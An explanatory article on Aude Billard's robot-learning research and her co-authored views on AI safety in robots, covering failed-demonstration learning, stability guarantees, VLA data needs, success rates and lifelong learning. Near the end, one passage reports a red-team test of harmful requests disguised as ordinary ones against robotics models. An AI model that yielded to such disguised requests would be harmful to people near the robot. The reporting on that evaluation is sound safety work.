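"Donut as I Do" replaces each bell-shaped cluster with a ring-shaped one. When the robot explores as widely as possible, the "donut" for one joint is 2N₁ − N₂, where N₁ is a much wider bell curve than the original and N₂ has the same centre but is half as wide as N₁. The two terms cancel at the centre, leaving a broad hill with a hole in the middle. The velocity the person used becomes unlikely, and somewhat faster or slower velocities become likely. The hole is wider where the person's attempts varied more, so the robot explores further from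 them there and stays closer where they agreed.

In *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012), Grollman and Billard reported two tasks that used a single joint. In one, the robot had to flip a foam block from the edge of a table so that it landed on end. In the other, it had to launch a ball into a basket with a catapult. The robot started from two failed demonstrations, with no score to guide it, and succeeded after an average of 4.2 attempts at the first task and 6.7 at the second.

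In EPFL's *When robots learn from our mistakes*, Grollman said the approach lets the robot "above all, outperform the human", but the results are more mixed. In a version where the robot did receive a score, it needed fewer attempts than people to flip the block (4.3 versus 5.2) but more to hit the basket (7.7 versus 3.5).

The idea worked less well on harder problems. In tests with up to four adjustable parameters, such as the speed and angle of a simulated golf shot, simply searching near the person's last attempt worked best overall. Even this took from 45 to nearly 65,000 tries on one of the more difficult tasks, depending on whose failures the robot started from. Grollman and Billard concluded that the robot needed more feedback, perhaps just a person saying "better" or "worse" after each try.

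Rai, de Chambrier and Billard later applied a version of the method to ping-pong in *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*. The robot learned faster from failed human demonstrations than by random search, especially when there were more parameters to set.

### From single movements to longer skills

In 2017 Billard won a European Research Council grant for a project on how humans and robots acquire skills. She also wrote a textbook on the dynamical systems approach with Figueroa and Sina Mirrazavi Salehian, who had led the work on soft catching. Their course slides, *Learning and adaptive control for robots* (2022), present SEDS as an alternative to older ways of handling nonlinear systems, such as approximating them by linear ones near a point or testing their stability numerically.

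In January 2026, LASA reported a robotic hand that can grasp with either side and detach from its arm to crawl towards an object. Figueroa now has her own laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Its SymSkill (2026) addresses tasks that require several movements in the right order. A guarantee of reaching one target does not cover such tasks. SymSkill uses demonstrations to learn both the movements and the symbols that a planner needs to order them.

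## Her published views on the limits and safety of AI in robots

Billard has published her views on AI in robotics mainly in two co-written articles. She wrote the first, *Trends and challenges in robot manipulation* (Billard and Kragic, 2019), with Danica Kragic, a roboticist at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. It reviewed how well robots could handle objects. While president of IEEE RAS, Billard led the writing of the second, "A roadmap for AI in robotics", which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in June 2025. The preprint is Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), *Which AI for robotics?*. It has eleven authors, including Kragic, so its claims are the group's and not Billard's alone.

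Both articles conclude that robots cannot depend on learning alone, but the reasons changed. In 2019, no robot could easily wash dishes by hand, button a shirt or peel a potato. Billard and Kragic credited machine learning with much of the recent progress, but wrote that "solving all problems by solely relying on learning is not a viable solution". They objected that trial and error is slow and can damage the robot, that simulators modelled soft objects poorly, and that there may be no human expert to copy if a task is dangerous or needs extreme precision. They discussed safety mostly in terms of the robot's body and sensors, and called for soft, light machines that can detect people.

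By 2025, the group was also worried about the learned controller itself, because it can fail in ways nobody can predict or explain. The roadmap covers large language models, which the 2019 review does not mention.

### What limits learning from demonstration

According to Billard and colleagues, the main limitation of learning from demonstration has been that it needs a person who knows the task well, often for many training sessions. Some of the remedies they list come from Billard's laboratory, such as learning from failed demonstrations and active learning, in which the robot asks for a demonstration only when it needs one. Another remedy is to combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning. In one version, inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm infers the reward from the demonstrations, so the designer does not have to specify it.

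Training data is also scarce. Developers of language models could download existing text, but there is no comparable store of joint movements and contact forces. A program can master the board game Go by playing billions of games against itself, but a robot arm would wear out long before it completed that many trials. The group's suggestions included correcting simulators with real measurements and pooling data from different robots. In one such pooling project, a policy trained on the pooled data could perform a task better than one trained only on data for that task. The group was less hopeful about "factories of human demonstrators", which can cover well-defined tasks but not everything people do at home.

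Skills also transfer poorly between robot bodies. After five or eight years of use, a robot may need a new gripper or motor. Suppose the new gripper is four centimetres longer. If the controller calculates the hand's position from the joint angles, an engineer can enter the new length. A network that goes directly from camera images to joint commands has no such setting, and may push the fingers four centimetres too far until someone retrains it. According to the roadmap, no good algorithm was known for adapting automatically to even small changes like this. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) still described transfer between bodies as extremely difficult.

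The group wanted non-roboticists who know a job to be able to teach it to a robot with spoken instructions and a few demonstrations. They rejected the alternative, in which experts with advanced degrees spend weeks collecting data for every new task.

### Vision-language-action models and how much data they need

The newest systems in the roadmap are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn images and verbal instructions into robot actions. A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the approach the group describes, engineers represent robot movements as tokens too, for example by dividing the range of a wrist joint into 256 steps and giving each step its own token. They then train the network on images and text from the internet together with recordings of robots, so that it can output movements the same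 way it outputs words. Knowledge from the internet, such as what a strawberry looks like, may then help the robot pick one up.

The group found the early results encouraging. They expected researchers to need several years to find suitable data, link vision to action reliably and get the models to anticipate the consequences of their actions.

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how much data such models need for one simple task. A low-cost arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. Cowling compared several policies, including two pretrained vision-language-action models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, and a network called ACT that learned the task from scratch. He tested each of them 40 times at each amount of data:

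| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| 25 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| 50 | 18 | 27 | 21 |
| 100 | 37 | 30 | 14 |
| 200 | 35 | 29 | 15 |

π0.5 did far better than ACT with 25 or fewer demonstrations, but had no measurable advantage with 100 or more. Demonstrations averaged 17 seconds, so 100 of them contain less than half an hour of recorded movement. For a task this simple, the number of training sessions is no longer much of an obstacle. LASA's SEDS had needed only six demonstrations to put blocks in a container, but it was given the container's coordinates, while these policies had to find the ball in camera images.

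Experts are still needed, however. When Cowling trained only a small set of weights added to π0.5, it succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. When he retrained the whole part of the network that generates movements, it succeeded in 130 of 200. A factory worker who knows the task but not neural networks would have had no way to choose between the two methods. Cowling tested one task on one arm, and he used the same number of training steps for every amount of data, so π0.5 might have kept improving with longer training.

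### The argument for combining learning with control theory

The roadmap's safety argument has four steps:

1. Robots that work near people can injure them.
2. Regulators will not approve such robots unless developers can predict their behaviour, guarantee their performance, and explain and correct their failures.
3. Model-free deep learning, in which a network learns without an explicit model of the robot or its surroundings, cannot yet meet these requirements.
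4. Developers should therefore combine learning with explicit models and with control methods that carry guarantees.

Robots can injure people, but the risk varies between machines. Billard and Kragic described light arms that sense unexpected contact, and heavier ones that need cameras to detect people. The roadmap applies the argument to uses where a robot could harm someone, such as medicine, transport and housework.

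The claim about regulators is the weakest step. The group wrote that "no regulatory agency would approve their use unless their behavior can be predicted", but cited no law or ruling. Billard and Kragic had pointed out in 2019 that industry no longer relied entirely on fences to keep people away from robots, and that a newer technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, aimed to minimise and mitigate risk. A manufacturer can do this by limiting an arm's speed and force, which may make the arm acceptably safe even if nobody can predict every movement it makes.

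Driverless cars are another partial counterexample. The roadmap mentions trials of fully autonomous cars in certain cities. Nobody can predict how such a car will behave in every traffic situation, so the authorities have to rely partly on restrictions and on statistics such as accidents per kilometre. Regulators may be stricter with a robot that lifts patients out of bed, but the general claim is too strong. More plausibly, they will want good evidence that serious harm is rare, which could include an explanation of how the robot works.

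The claim about deep learning is better supported for predicting failures than for correcting them. One of Cowling's policies, Diffusion Policy, failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. The demonstrations typically began with almost three seconds before the operator moved, and the policy had apparently learned to stay at the starting position. After Cowling cut these pauses from the recordings, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts. He had found a likely cause and a remedy, but only after seeing the failure. The pauses also don't fully explain the failure, since ACT and π0.5 learned from the same uncut recordings and started every time.

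The roadmap gives several examples of the combination it recommends. A network can propose a grasp, and an algorithm with a physical model can then refine it. Developers can also add a penalty to the quantity that the network minimizes during training:

total loss = prediction error + λ × violation

Here "violation" measures how far the policy breaks a condition such as stability, and λ sets how heavily that is penalized. A penalty makes violations less likely but does not rule them out in situations missing from the training data. SEDS, by contrast, accepts only solutions that meet its stability condition, so the condition is guaranteed to hold at every position.

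A guarantee of stability covers only part of what can go wrong. If the camera mistakes a person's fingers for the handle of a cup, SEDS will still reliably bring the robot's hand to the fingers. The group gives the example of a laboratory robot that pours chemicals and has to know what happens when an acid is mixed with a base, which a proof of stability does not cover. The roadmap therefore calls for explicit models of actions and their consequences as well as control theory.

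The recommendation also makes sense without the claim about regulators. If engineers can prove that an arm never exceeds a certain speed near a person, they don't have to test that and can use their tests for properties they cannot prove.

### What a 96% success rate shows

Vision-language-action models have improved quickly since the roadmap. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable model of this kind in November 2026. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) described a trial of it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers with a 96% success rate. Another model monitored the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Gemini Robotics 2.5 can also control a robot with two-fingered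 grippers, but this does not show that a skill learned on one body transfers to the other without new training.

The laboratory results were more mixed. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that the success rate for closing a toolbox had risen from 0% with an earlier model to 93%. The rate had risen from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

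These results address some of the roadmap's doubts about what such models can do, but they don't provide the guarantees it calls for. A guarantee covers every case that meets its assumptions, whereas a success rate is an average over the cases tested, and its precision depends on the number of trials. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google DeepMind had not disclosed the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate would be about 80% to 99%, compared with about 90% to 98% for 96 of 100.

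Small errors also add up. Suppose 96% is the success rate for a single bracket, a container needs ten brackets, and the errors are independent. The chance of filling the container correctly is 0.96¹⁰, or 66%, so about one container in three would have at least one mistake.

Testing is a slow way to show that a serious accident is very rare. If an accident has probability p in each attempt, the chance of n attempts without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that accidents happen less than once in 100,000 attempts, a company would need about 300,000 attempts without an accident. At one attempt a minute, that takes almost seven months of continuous operation. A large fleet could do it much faster, but a change to the robot or its surroundings could make the old results irrelevant. In Cowling's tests, for example, five versions of Diffusion Policy trained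 on the uncut recordings started moving in 2 of 50 attempts in dim light and in 16 of 50 in bright light.

A single rate also doesn't show how serious the failures are. In 282 of Cowling's 1,340 attempts, the arm never started, which is harmless. In 48 others, it hit the basket, the table or a camera. Both count equally as failures, but a collision matters much more if someone's hand is on the table.

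A success rate can be enough to decide whether to use a robot when failures have minor consequences and are easy to notice, and when the robot works under the conditions in which it was tested. Sorting brackets may be such a task if a worker checks the containers and the robot cannot hit anyone hard. The decision is then mostly about cost. Lifting a patient is different because a single failure can cause a permanent injury.

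Average rates are also less informative when someone is trying to cause a failure. Alongside the new model, Google DeepMind published a test of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. 凤凰网 reported that another of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of these attacks, up from 82% for an earlier robotics model. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who finds one request that works can reuse it.

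### Robots that keep learning after sale

The roadmap's long-term goal is lifelong learning, in which a robot keeps acquiring skills throughout its working life. No initial set of training data could prepare it for everything it will meet in a home. Continued learning makes certification difficult, because an inspector tests the policy the robot has at the time, and the results don't cover later updates to it.

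The new policy may also be worse at old tasks. A neural network usually stores many skills in the same weights, so adjusting them for a new task can disrupt an earlier skill. A robot that learns to load a dishwasher might become less reliable at stopping when a child reaches in. Billard and colleagues asked how to ensure that a robot had not forgotten something important it could do the day before. They also asked how to test a system when nobody knows in advance what it will encounter or what it will learn from it.

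They suggested that learning should run in parallel with a control module that uses only already validated policies, though they did not claim to have an answer. A manufacturer could then hold back each new policy until it had passed the old tests again. This would catch forgetting only in situations the tests cover, and it would slow learning.

Control methods can help with part of the problem. With LPV-DS, for example, engineers would not have to prove stability again after each update. They would still have to check everything else, including whether the robot avoids people and has learned the right task. The robot also has to try things out to learn, and the group called for research on how to make this safe for the robot and its surroundings.

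The group also argued that people must be able to explain what a robot did before they can hold anyone accountable for an accident, and that closed-source control software may make this difficult. A hospital that buys a robot with such software might have to depend on the supplier to investigate its own product.

### Energy and materials

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Billard discussed the environmental impact of robots. Her example, as Robohub describes it, is a robot that installs solar panels much faster and more precisely than a person. The robot contains expensive materials and a heavy battery that needs recharging every few hours. If building and running it costs more than the clean energy is worth, the robot is hard to call sustainable. She argued that roboticists can no longer ignore the energy their machines use or the finite resources in their electronics.

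The robot's benefit depends on what would have happened without it. If it installs a thousand rooftop panels one month earlier than a human crew would have, the benefit is one month of electricity from those panels, not their lifetime output. If no crew is available, the benefit is much larger.

The roadmap raises the same issue for software. It says robots could speed up battery recycling, solar installation and home renovation, but calls on developers to use less computing power and to reuse data and algorithms. According to Cowling's figures, adapting π0.5 to the ball task took about ten and a half hours on one data-centre graphics processor, on top of the original training. This is modest for a robot that will do the same job for years, but it adds up if every new task needs another run.

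### Broadcasts on weapons, jobs and regret

Billard also discusses robots in the Swiss media. The website Avis d'experts, which lists her under EPFL, records 15 appearances between 2013 and 2026. They include "Killer robots, war 4.0" in November 2017, "What will tomorrow's jobs look like?" in October 2021 and a debate in January 2023 on whether robots could relieve labour shortages. In May 2023, she took part in a programme on scientists who regret their inventions. The titles don't show what she said or whether she has regrets of her own.

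In their 2019 article, Billard and Kragic expected that robots able to handle completely unfamiliar objects would bring "a major manufacturing revolution", affecting most work that relies on dexterity. They did not say whether this would leave fewer jobs overall. The roadmap warns against misuse in general terms but takes no position on autonomous weapons. Neither article discusses catastrophic risk from AI, so Billard's views on it can't be inferred from them.
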